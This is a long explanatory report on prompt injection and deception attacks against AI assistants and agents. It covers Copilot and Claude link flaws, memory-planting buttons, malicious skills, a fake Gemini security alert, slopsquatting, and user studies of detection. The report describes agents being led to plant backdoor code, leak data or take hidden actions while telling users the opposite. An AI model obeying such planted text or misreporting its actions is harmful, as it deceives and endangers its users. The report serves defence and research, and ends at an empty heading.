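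In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in how Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, handled such links. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, Copilot ran the text in a link as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. One click by the user let the researchers obtain the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and the theft continued after the user closed the chat, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported. Copilot received most of its instructions later, from the researchers' server, so a user who read the text in the link would not have learned what the researchers were trying to obtain. Varonis had reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

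The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, but Varonis later found a similar one there. The Next Web reported in June that a crafted link on a genuine microsoft.com address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Varonis then published a third case, *CoSnitch* (2026), in which an undocumented setting in a link could make Copilot Personal run prefilled text at once. Normally, the text stayed in the box until the user pressed Enter. Microsoft received that report in December 2025 and shipped the fix on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used the flaw in those eight months.

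Claude had similar problems. On its website, the user still had to press Enter to send text from a link, but *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) showed that the message box could hide part of what Claude would receive. A user could read every visible word and still submit an attacker's instructions. Claude's desktop application sent the text without waiting for the user to press Enter, and it folded long messages so that only the opening lines showed.

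Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes how the desktop flaw let one unread message affect the rest of a conversation. At first Claude only drew a picture. When the user later asked for a program, Claude added code that would let the attacker control the computer. If an approval prompt appeared, it concerned a file the user had requested, so the user had good reason to approve it. Anthropic has corrected the message box and made the desktop application wait for the user. Another researcher had independently reported the desktop flaw, which suggests that attackers could have found it too.

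### Buttons that plant a memory

Researchers revealed those link flaws in demonstrations, but ordinary companies already use prefilled links to influence assistants. A visitor clicks a "Summarise with AI" button on a web page and gets a summary from their own assistant. The link sends the assistant both the request for a summary and a request to remember the site's owner as a trusted source. Many assistants keep saved facts and preferences between conversations, so one click can affect answers for months.

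Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners can add the buttons with freely available software, whose promoters say it gets sites cited more often in AI answers.

Suppose the school secretary clicks such a button on a coach company's blog. Weeks later she asks her assistant which company to use, and it recommends that one. She has probably forgotten the button, and she may assume that the assistant compared several companies. But the assistant has a stored line that looks like her own preference. Under OpenAI's revised guidance, memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America, so even a model that follows the guidance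 could be misled.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the memory. The count also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in an email. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft's examples of serious harm, such as a business owner who puts the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

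The button changes the reader's own assistant without the reader's permission. It differs in this way from trying to rank higher in a search engine, which changes nothing that belongs to the reader, though the companies might argue that both are ordinary marketing. A fraudster could use the same method to recommend a fake investment site.

### Skills that a person installs

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that teaches an agent to do a particular task. The person typically sees a name and a short description in an online catalogue, while the agent receives the full instructions whenever it uses the skill, including in new conversations, until somebody removes the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that harmful content can be in the instructions, in the programs, or in the description, where it influences which skill the agent selects.

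*SkillsMetric* (2026) treats skills as a separate route for prompt injection, because their instructions are in installed files and the user never types them. The user does choose to install the skill, however. An agent could reasonably ignore instructions in a web page, but it has to follow a skill's instructions for the skill to be useful. Installing a skill is therefore like permanently pasting in a prompt, with the added danger that the skill's programs may run on the user's computer.

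Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of them, or about one in 600. It also cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub catalogue, roughly a fifth of the total. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 highly malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted duplicate skills separately.

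These figures are compatible, because attackers can flood one catalogue while others stay fairly clean, and researchers confirm fewer cases when they demand stronger proof. For someone choosing a skill, the rate in the catalogue they use is probably more relevant than the overall average. None of the figures measures how many people installed the malicious skills.

### Showing the whole request before it runs

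The most direct defence against prefilled links is to make the person read the text and send it themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, never sends a prompt from a link automatically. It shows the warning "Prompt from an external link" until the user sends or clears the text. If the prompt is longer than 1,000 characters, the warning includes its length and an instruction to scroll through all of it. Zed, a code editor, has a similar warning. Barmase's *agent_ui* describes how Zed also removes certain invisible characters and long runs of blank lines, and how its code now makes it impossible for an outside link to send a prompt automatically.

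Reading the prompt in the box before sending it works well for a short, plain request. It fails completely if the box doesn't show everything the model will receive, as happened with Claude's website, so the display and the message have to come from the same text. It also fails if the prompt is gibberish, which nobody can check, or if it looks harmless but directs the assistant to fetch more instructions elsewhere.

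Long prompts are a harder problem, because somebody who clicks a button to avoid reading an article is unlikely to read a page of instructions first. Assistants could refuse long prompts from links, but honest companies use them too. Anthropic's documentation suggests storing a long prompt as a skill and putting only the skill's name in the link. The link is then easy to read, but the person doesn't see the instructions unless they open the skill.

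### Marking text that the user did not write

The application can usually detect whether text was typed, pasted or loaded from a link, and it could pass this information to the model. OpenAI's 2025 document already had a category for untrusted text, which has no authority by default. Varonis recommends that companies treat prefilled prompts as untrusted throughout a task, including when the assistant repeats an action or follows up on it.

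If an assistant followed no instructions supplied by a link, the "summarise" button would stop working. As a compromise, the assistant could answer such prompts but get the user's separate agreement before accessing email, files or memory. Anthropic explains that Claude's desktop application does something similar when a link names a folder to work in: it treats the folder as untrusted and asks the user to confirm it.

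Marks showing where text came from are much less informative for pasted text. People often paste their own notes and drafts, and the clipboard doesn't show who wrote them. If an assistant treated all pasted text as hostile, it would constantly question its user about their own work. A copied prompt that the user then edits has two authors, so no single mark describes it correctly. The model may also fail to follow a mark, since it reads everything as one stream of text. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its rules. Limits on tools are more dependable when ordinary software enforces them outside the model.

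Installed skills need a different kind of mark, because the user wants the agent to follow them. A catalogue can show who published a skill and whether it has changed since a reviewer looked at it. That makes an impostor easier to spot but doesn't prove that the publisher is honest.

### Asking before the memory changes

An assistant could ask the user to approve each proposed memory before saving it. The secretary would then learn that the button had tried to do more than summarise an article. To be useful, the request would have to show the memory's exact words and the website they came from. But a note that a site is a good source on coach travel looks harmless, and she might accept it without much thought. People would also tire of these requests if they appeared for every small preference. Asking only about memories that come from links, web pages or pasted text would reduce the interruptions,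 but the assistant would have to keep track of each memory's source.

If nothing blocks a planted memory, the user has to find it afterwards. Microsoft advises people to look through their list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Varonis warns that many users don't know the list exists, and that a planted memory in Copilot stays until somebody deletes it by hand, even if the user changes their password. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The references may help because the user can check them elsewhere, but the assistant still has the planted memory, which could affect its explanation.

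## How can an assistant's answer be made to deceive its user?

An attacker can put a false statement in a web page, email or file that an assistant reads as part of its ordinary work, without needing the user to pass it on. The assistant may then repeat the statement in its answer. The user reads it in the assistant's words, without most of the signs that might have shown it was false.

### What a statement loses on the way to the screen

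Suppose the school secretary receives a fraudulent email. If she opens it herself, she can see the sender's full address, notice a blurred logo or an odd greeting, and check where a link leads before clicking. If she asks her assistant for a summary, the application passes the email's contents to the language model, which writes a few sentences that appear in the same panel and typeface as the assistant's other answers. The spelling is correct and the tone is calm, however badly the thief wrote. The summary may well leave out the sender's address, and it can't reproduce the layout.

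A falsehood can get into the summary in two ways. The email may openly make a false claim that the assistant repeats, as in the coach payment. That summary reports the email accurately, but it misleads the secretary if it leaves out the words "the sender claims". Or the email may contain a prompt injection with instructions for what the assistant should write. The secretary may not be able to see the injected text, because the model receives the email's underlying contents rather than the page displayed on her screen. The summary can then include statements that she wouldn't find in the email even if she read every word.

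### A false security alert in Gemini's summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack of the second kind on Google's assistant, Gemini. A researcher reported it to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI products.

The attacker sends an email that looks harmless but contains an instruction to Gemini in text the recipient can't see in Gmail. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. When the recipient opens it and clicks the button for a summary, Gemini receives the hidden instruction with the rest of the email and follows it. At the end of the summary, it adds a warning that the recipient's Gmail password is no longer safe, with a phone number to call. Anyone who calls reaches the attacker, who can ask for the password.

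The warning is convincing because Gemini is part of Gmail, so an alert about a Gmail account seems to come from Google. Rereading the email doesn't help much, because the recipient finds no mention of a password there and may conclude that Gemini used other information about the account. Figueroa rated the risk moderate because criminals could send such emails in bulk but would still need people to request a summary and act on it.

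A month earlier, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had described filters that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and extra text that instructs the model to keep to the user's task. Google said Gemini also removes suspicious links, doesn't load images from outside addresses, asks for confirmation before some risky actions, and tells users when it has blocked something. After Figueroa's disclosure, Google told Knutsson (2025), in *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, that it was deploying updated safeguards and had not seen criminals use the technique. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*, also found no verified victims, but noted a report that some of the defences were not yet fully in place.

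Removing suspicious links would not have stopped this alert, because it contained a phone number and no link. The filters might have stopped it by catching the hidden instruction. Google's example of a genuine warning is a yellow banner separate from the answer, but a user who has learned that Gemini gives security warnings may not pay attention to where they appear, and could mistake the fake alert for a real one.

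### False links and phone numbers on genuine websites

An attacker can also plant text in a link to a genuine website. Working for the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025, *Cato CTRL Threat Research*) tested this on browsers with built-in assistants. A user who follows the link reaches the real site, such as a bank's, and the page is unchanged. But the browser gives the assistant the full web address, including the attacker's text. When the user asks an ordinary question about the bank's services, the answer may include a false support number or a link to a fake login page.

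The user has good reason to trust the answer, because the bank's address is correct and the assistant is their own. The bank can't detect the attack either, since its server never receives the added text.

Perplexity's Comet browser displayed the false numbers and working links. Microsoft's Copilot for Edge did too, but Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link. Gemini for Chrome displayed the false text but often turned its links into Google searches, which made it harder to reach the attacker's site. The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and on OpenAI's browser, Atlas. In another test, a planted instruction made all three vulnerable assistants give a false drug dose while the user was on a medical page. Edge's confirmation and Chrome's rewritten links would not protect a user who called a false number or took the wrong dose.

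The three companies responded differently. Microsoft confirmed the flaw in September 2025 and reported a fix on 27 October. The service that handles reports for Perplexity first closed the case because it saw no effect on security. Perplexity later admitted the case had gone wrong, treated it as critical, and completed its fix on 18 November. Google classed the problem as low severity and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and it remained unresolved when Simonovich published on 25 November. Simonovich used demonstration websites and reported no real victims.

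### Imitation assistant panels

Some false answers come from an imitation of the assistant. Many browsers show their assistant in a panel beside the web page. SquareX, a browser security company, demonstrated that a malicious browser extension can draw a copy of this panel and write its own answers there. The user might have installed the extension because it was disguised as something useful. According to CyberInsider's *New AI Sidebar Spoofing attack impacts Comet and Atlas browsers*, an attacker might also have taken over a legitimate extension after its release.

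SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three cases on Comet. One user asks how to sell cryptocurrency and gets good instructions with a link to a counterfeit login page. Another asks for file-sharing sites and ends up giving an attacker access to Gmail and Google Drive. A third asks how to install a programming tool and gets the correct steps, except that one command gives an attacker control of the computer. SquareX found that the attack was also possible on Brave, Edge and Firefox. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* suggests that people rarely double-check a built-in assistant because it feels like a natural part of the browser.

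Better training for the model makes no difference here, because the model never receives the question. Filters and labels that the AI company adds to its own answers don't help either, because the extension can leave them out or copy them. Prevention depends on browser companies checking extensions, and on employers and individuals installing fewer of them. Browser companies could also draw the real panel in a part of the window that extensions can't cover. That would help users who know where it belongs, but others might still trust a good copy inside the page.

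### Software packages that models invent

An assistant can mislead its user even when nobody has planted anything. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker uploads harmful code under one of these names, the next programmer who follows the recommendation installs it. The attacker doesn't have to contact the programmer or interfere with the assistant.

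The practice is called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to a conversation in April 2025, although the security researcher Bar Lanyado had documented such attacks in 2023.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated their test on newer models. The original study used 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The researchers gave them programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and some that a language model had written, and collected 576,000 code samples. They checked the recommended packages against lists from the two registries and found that 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and the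 models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. None of the five models did better than the best commercial model in the original study, which had a rate of 3.59%. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, now had a rate similar to the commercial ones, at 4.8%. Rates may still be much higher for smaller open models and much lower for assistants that look packages up before answering, neither of which Churilov tested.

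A package name that many models invent is more useful to an attacker than one that appears once. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a harmful package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' assistants. But the registries don't let outsiders register all of these names, and attackers seem to have used few of the rest. Roughly 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) were registered within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the code in most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

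Churilov's list of the most widely invented names was accidentally public for six months and could have attracted attackers, but the names on it were registered no more often than the others. The comparison was small and could have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

Package managers protect people from fake installation pages but don't help here, because they fetch whatever is registered under the name. Checking that the package exists works only until an attacker registers it. A programmer learns more from its age, its publisher and the number of other projects that use it. Employers can also allow only reviewed packages, although programmers then have to wait when they need a new one.

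### Harmful actions behind a normal-looking reply

When an answer contains a false link or an invented package, the user usually takes the harmful step. An agent can take that step itself and then give a reply that hides what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested this. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review. The attacker tries to make the agent post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted five stars.

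The competition had 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They controlled a single piece of text that the agent read, such as an email, a file or a web page. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't single out a particular company. Dziemian and colleagues give these success rates in their discussion of the results:

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
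|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest. Opus still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so roughly half of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. Seven scenarios checked only the action, so some of the 8,648 successes may have come with a reply that revealed the attack. No people judged the replies, so the results don't measure how often users notice such deception.

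The rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants had advantages that real attackers seldom have: they could read the conversation in advance, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their additional filters. But the rates also include trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, about 13% succeeded. A real attacker can also try many times, and an agent may read thousands of messages from strangers.

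The models in the competition date from 2025, and at least one has a more resistant successor. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models in the competition between 44% and 81% of the time, so its weaknesses were rarely unique to it. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training isn't enough and that developers should also limit what agents can do and prevent text from strangers from influencing what agents do next.

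Users could discover a hidden action by reading the agent's log. Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for most people to inspect effectively, so users often read only the reply.

### Can filters stop prompt injection altogether?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no filter can stop every attack without also blocking some honest requests. Many defences look for instructions in material that should contain only information, but honest emails are full of instructions, and a harmful email may contain only a false statement. In one of their examples, someone emails to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. An agent should process the refund only if the approval is real, but the email's wording is the same either way.

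Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. They apply this theory to agents' actions. An attacker who lies convincingly about any of these factors, such as who sent a request or what the user has agreed to, can make a harmful action look appropriate.

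A short proof supports the argument. If an honest request and an attack leave the agent with exactly the same evidence, after all the checks it can make, it must comply with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that complies with 90% of such requests will carry out 90% of the attacks, but lowering that rate to 10% means refusing 90% of the honest requests.

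Their experiments suggest that current filters handle such cases poorly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed an authority the user hadn't given or made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, told them apart about as well as guessing would. The test was hard because the filter saw only the email and not what the user had authorised. In another experiment, a model wrote and revised emails to persuade an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message without permission. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with less than 1% for unrevised emails. The successful emails typically included false evidence that the user had already agreed. The attacking model had seen the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 tries per scenario, so ordinary criminals might succeed less often.

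The best reply is that the proof holds but covers only cases in which the agent can't tell an honest request from an attack, and better checks make those cases rarer. An agent could look for the approval in the department's own records or ask the head directly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention such checks and write that their argument "does not mean defenses are futile". They also found that clear limits help, though they tested this without an attacker. When users stated that messages to outsiders needed their approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending unauthorised ones, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%.

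Developers can also limit the damage even if the assistant doesn't recognise the lie. If the school's agent can't send money to a new account until the bank has matched the account number to the coach company's name, the thief's email does much less harm. Google combines such fixed limits with training and filters. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on", but reports that training has reduced the success of attacks on Gemini without making it less efficient at ordinary work.

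The two sides agree that filters won't eliminate prompt injection, but disagree about how many useful tasks depend on claims that nobody can check. An agent that handles refund requests from a fixed list of staff can verify most of what it needs, but one that answers all of a person's email can't. Asking the person every time may not help, because they may have no more evidence than the agent does.

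The dilemma is also much weaker when an assistant only has to report something. An assistant that summarises the refund email doesn't need to decide whether the approval is real. It can write that the sender claims to have approval, which is true either way.

### What the interface can show and withhold

Figueroa recommends that AI companies visually separate an assistant's own text from the material it quotes. If the agent had told the school secretary "the email claims that the school confirmed the new account", she would have known that the claim came from the email. The separation is unreliable if the model decides what to mark as a quotation, because an attacker can inject text that instructs it not to. Ordinary software can reliably show the sender's address and the original passage beside the summary. This works well for one email, but the display becomes cluttered when an answer combines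 twenty.

Google could also show genuine security warnings only in a fixed place where the model can't write, and tell users that any warning inside a summary is fake. Users who didn't know this would still be at risk.

Showing sources restores some of the lost cues, since a user who opens the original email can see who sent it. But a link to the source can also make a planted falsehood look better supported. In Simonovich's example, the link would lead to the bank's real website, and many users would recognize the page and stop checking. Figueroa proposes letting users ask why a line appeared in an answer, which would reveal any hidden text behind it. Software could also compare every phone number and link in an answer with the visible text of its source, and remove those that don't appear there. That would have caught the false Gmail alert and the false bank numbers, but not the thief's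 account number, which was visible in the email.

Gemini checks links and replaces those it flags as unsafe with "suspicious link removed". Such checks work best against addresses that someone has already reported, and attackers can register new ones quickly. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how Gemini also routes links through a google.com address and cuts off suspicious answers. Edge's confirmation message leaves the decision to the user, who has to recognise that the address is wrong.

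The strictest defence is to limit what an answer can contain. Gemini doesn't load outside images, which prevents attackers from using them to steal private data, as happened with the copied prompt on LeChat, but this doesn't keep false statements out of the answer. Figueroa suggests scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or removing them. Many legitimate emails contain these too, but leaving a phone number out of a summary is only a small inconvenience to the user. A secretary who wants the coach driver's number can open the email, where she will also see the sender's address. If the number came from hidden text, she won't find it there.

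## How often do people notice that their assistant is deceiving them?

In the competition on hidden actions, a language model judged the agents' replies. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead tested 303 people who worked with compromised agents. When the only warning was a notice at the start, participants reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks. Alerts that interrupted their work raised this to 25.0%. People probably miss most deception of this kind, but problems with the study make the exact rates uncertain.

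### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues contrast this kind of attack, agent-mediated deception, with phishing. An unexpected email gives people a reason to be suspicious, but people who have given an agent a job mostly want to know whether the job is done.

The experiment took place in HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace built for it with a working email program, CVs and program code. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model; in trial runs with this model, 98.9% of the attacks succeeded. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. About half used language models every day, 89% had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

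Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection. In one, hidden text in a CV made a hiring agent overrate the candidate. In another, a tampered questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. Three scenarios involved the agent's memory or stored information. For example, an agent that had arranged a medical appointment mentioned the person's heart surgery in a flight booking, and an email agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted the exchange. In the last scenario, a travel agent added $10 to one taxi company's fare so that a rival looked cheaper.

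Each person did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes and got one of three kinds of warning. One group saw a single notice at the start, much like a cookie banner. Another saw a small icon and reminder beside every reply. When the agent produced suspicious output, the third group got an alert they had to acknowledge before continuing.

A questionnaire about each task then asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer also described what had seemed wrong, and the researchers checked whether the description matched the attack. The paper's headline figure for correct descriptions is 2.7%, but this seems to cover only the people who got the one-time notice. The figure was 17.2% for those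 who got the interrupting alert.

### What the percentages count

The paper's text and its results table disagree about how many people got each warning.

| Warning | People, according to the text | People, according to the results table | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

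The percentages fit the group sizes in the results table only if they are shares of tasks, not people. At three tasks each, 183 people did 549 tasks and each group of 60 did 180. The rates then correspond to 47 of 549 tasks, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. According to the abstract, only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but another table in the paper shows that 85 of 303 people (28%) noticed something at least once.

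Li and colleagues say they assigned people at random and got balanced groups, but a random draw with equal odds would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. Unequal groups aren't a problem in themselves. But perhaps the researchers tested the one-time notice first and recruited people for the stronger warnings later, in which case the groups might have differed in other ways that affected the results.

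The increase from 8.6% is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for each person having answered about three tasks. The difference between the reminder and the alert is nine reports in 180 tasks, which could easily be chance. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that stronger warnings lead to more reports, but little evidence that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

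More reports don't necessarily mean better detection, because the study didn't measure false alarms. Every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how often participants would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about an honest agent. If they had done so for 8% of honest replies, a rate of 8.6% would mean they had detected almost nothing. A warning that made people doubt everything would also have increased reports, and someone who had just dismissed an alert about suspicious output had an obvious reason to answer "unsure". Describing an attack correctly takes more than vague unease, so the increase in correct descriptions from 2.7% to 17.2% is better evidence that the alerts helped.

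The questionnaires may also have made participants more suspicious as they went on. The one about cover letters included a statement that one letter contained manipulated content and a question about how serious participants thought this was. If the others also revealed an attack, participants already knew about one when they answered questions about their second and third tasks. People at work don't get this hint, so they might notice attacks less often.

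Some of the attacks left very little to notice, so the low detection rates don't just measure inattention. The email agent deleted the evidence, and a traveller can't tell that an agent has inflated a fare without looking it up elsewhere.

### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with IT expertise notice deception less often than everyone else. The experts noticed less often with all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the one-time notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. But the paper gives no significance test for these differences. Across all three warnings, the experts noticed in about 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and the others in about 84 of 552 (15.2%). By a standard test, a gap that large would occur about one time in five even if expertise made no difference.

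The two groups also did different tasks. According to the paper's appendix, people with relevant backgrounds were given a set of one medical and two coding tasks. If the attacks in that set were harder to spot, IT workers would have scored lower for that reason alone. In one of the coding tasks, the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. The paper doesn't report how many people were in each group, so a few individuals could account for the difference.

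People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a statistically significant difference. But a higher degree doesn't necessarily mean expertise in the task.

Expertise helped programmers fix a coding agent's mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The study had 36 programmers work with an agent that sometimes made errors its automatic checks didn't catch. No attacker was involved, and the programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six were beginners and seven were advanced.

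### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In HAT-Lab, people dealt with a whole task at once, so it's hard to tell which part of the agent's behaviour misled them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied only the reasons an AI system gives for its answers. Their 205 participants came from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. For each of the 30 wrong answers, a language model had written a plausible argument. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

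On average, people's trust ratings were only about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In the roughly two thirds of cases where people said they had relied on the explanation, trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59), and chance could explain the difference. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the ratings were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. However, participants chose their reason after seeing the answer, so those who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge because they had spotted it.

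People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions (4.73 against 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine, biology and business, but much less in mathematics, law and history.

Fan and colleagues tested more than a hundred combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout in the explanations. The most misleading combinations tended to resemble expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. With the top two, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones, by 0.91 and 0.86 points. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. The paper gives no significance tests for this ranking, and with so many combinations, some would rank highly by luck. The advantage of citations is more believable because it appeared in nearly every subject.

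But participants had little chance to check a citation. The survey warned anyone who left the page, and Fan and colleagues excluded nine people who left it more than five times. Readers outside the laboratory can look up the source. The experiment measured how convincing a citation looks, which matters most for readers who don't check it. It also measured trust rather than decisions, and participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer.

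In an earlier experiment with 1,199 people, deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024).

The most vulnerable groups differed between the two 2026 experiments. In the study of explanations, people under 25 and people without a bachelor's degree were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. In HAT-Lab, people under 35 noticed more than older people, and those with higher degrees noticed less. An employer who used either result to decide which staff to protect could easily choose the wrong ones.

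### Why people miss the deception

Li and colleagues think people become too absorbed in their task to pay much attention to security. Only 24% of the people who got the one-time notice said they had seen it, and one participant explained, "I was more focused on solving problems." This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from comments and questionnaires and did not measure attention. Similarly, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight of the people who supervised agents operating a screen described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

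Dissanayake and colleagues tried to measure attention with glasses that tracked the programmers' eyes, but found no reliable difference in eye movements between the errors that people fixed and those they missed. Time spent on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when programmers fixed the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time making the fix.

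Delegation may also make people less careful, because they hand over a task to stop thinking about its details. HAT-Lab can't confirm this, since nobody did the same tasks without an agent or received the same false information in an ordinary email. Its programmers did show how people can delegate the checking as well. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But in 23 of those, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five tasks, programmers produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it.

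Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it has stronger experimental support than the other explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

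*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes the mistake of following wrong advice from the mistake of failing to act because the system didn't prompt the person to. Many agent attacks depend on the second mistake. For example, a person reading a flight booking has to notice a medical detail that the agent never mentioned.

Fluent language might worsen automation bias, because a confident, well-written answer can seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that the studies it reviewed didn't test it directly. Fan and colleagues came closer to testing it by varying the tone and the evidence, but all their explanations were fluent. To measure the effect of fluency, they would also have needed clumsily worded explanations for the same answers.

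HAT-Lab also found that participants with little trust in the agent's output noticed a problem in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But they reported their trust after the task, on the same questionnaire as the question about noticing, so some may have lost trust because they had noticed a problem.

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they are doing, so a supervisor learns little by asking staff whether they are sure. In HAT-Lab, those who began the session confident that they could spot AI errors noticed no more than the others. The programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 errors they missed.

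### What warnings can do

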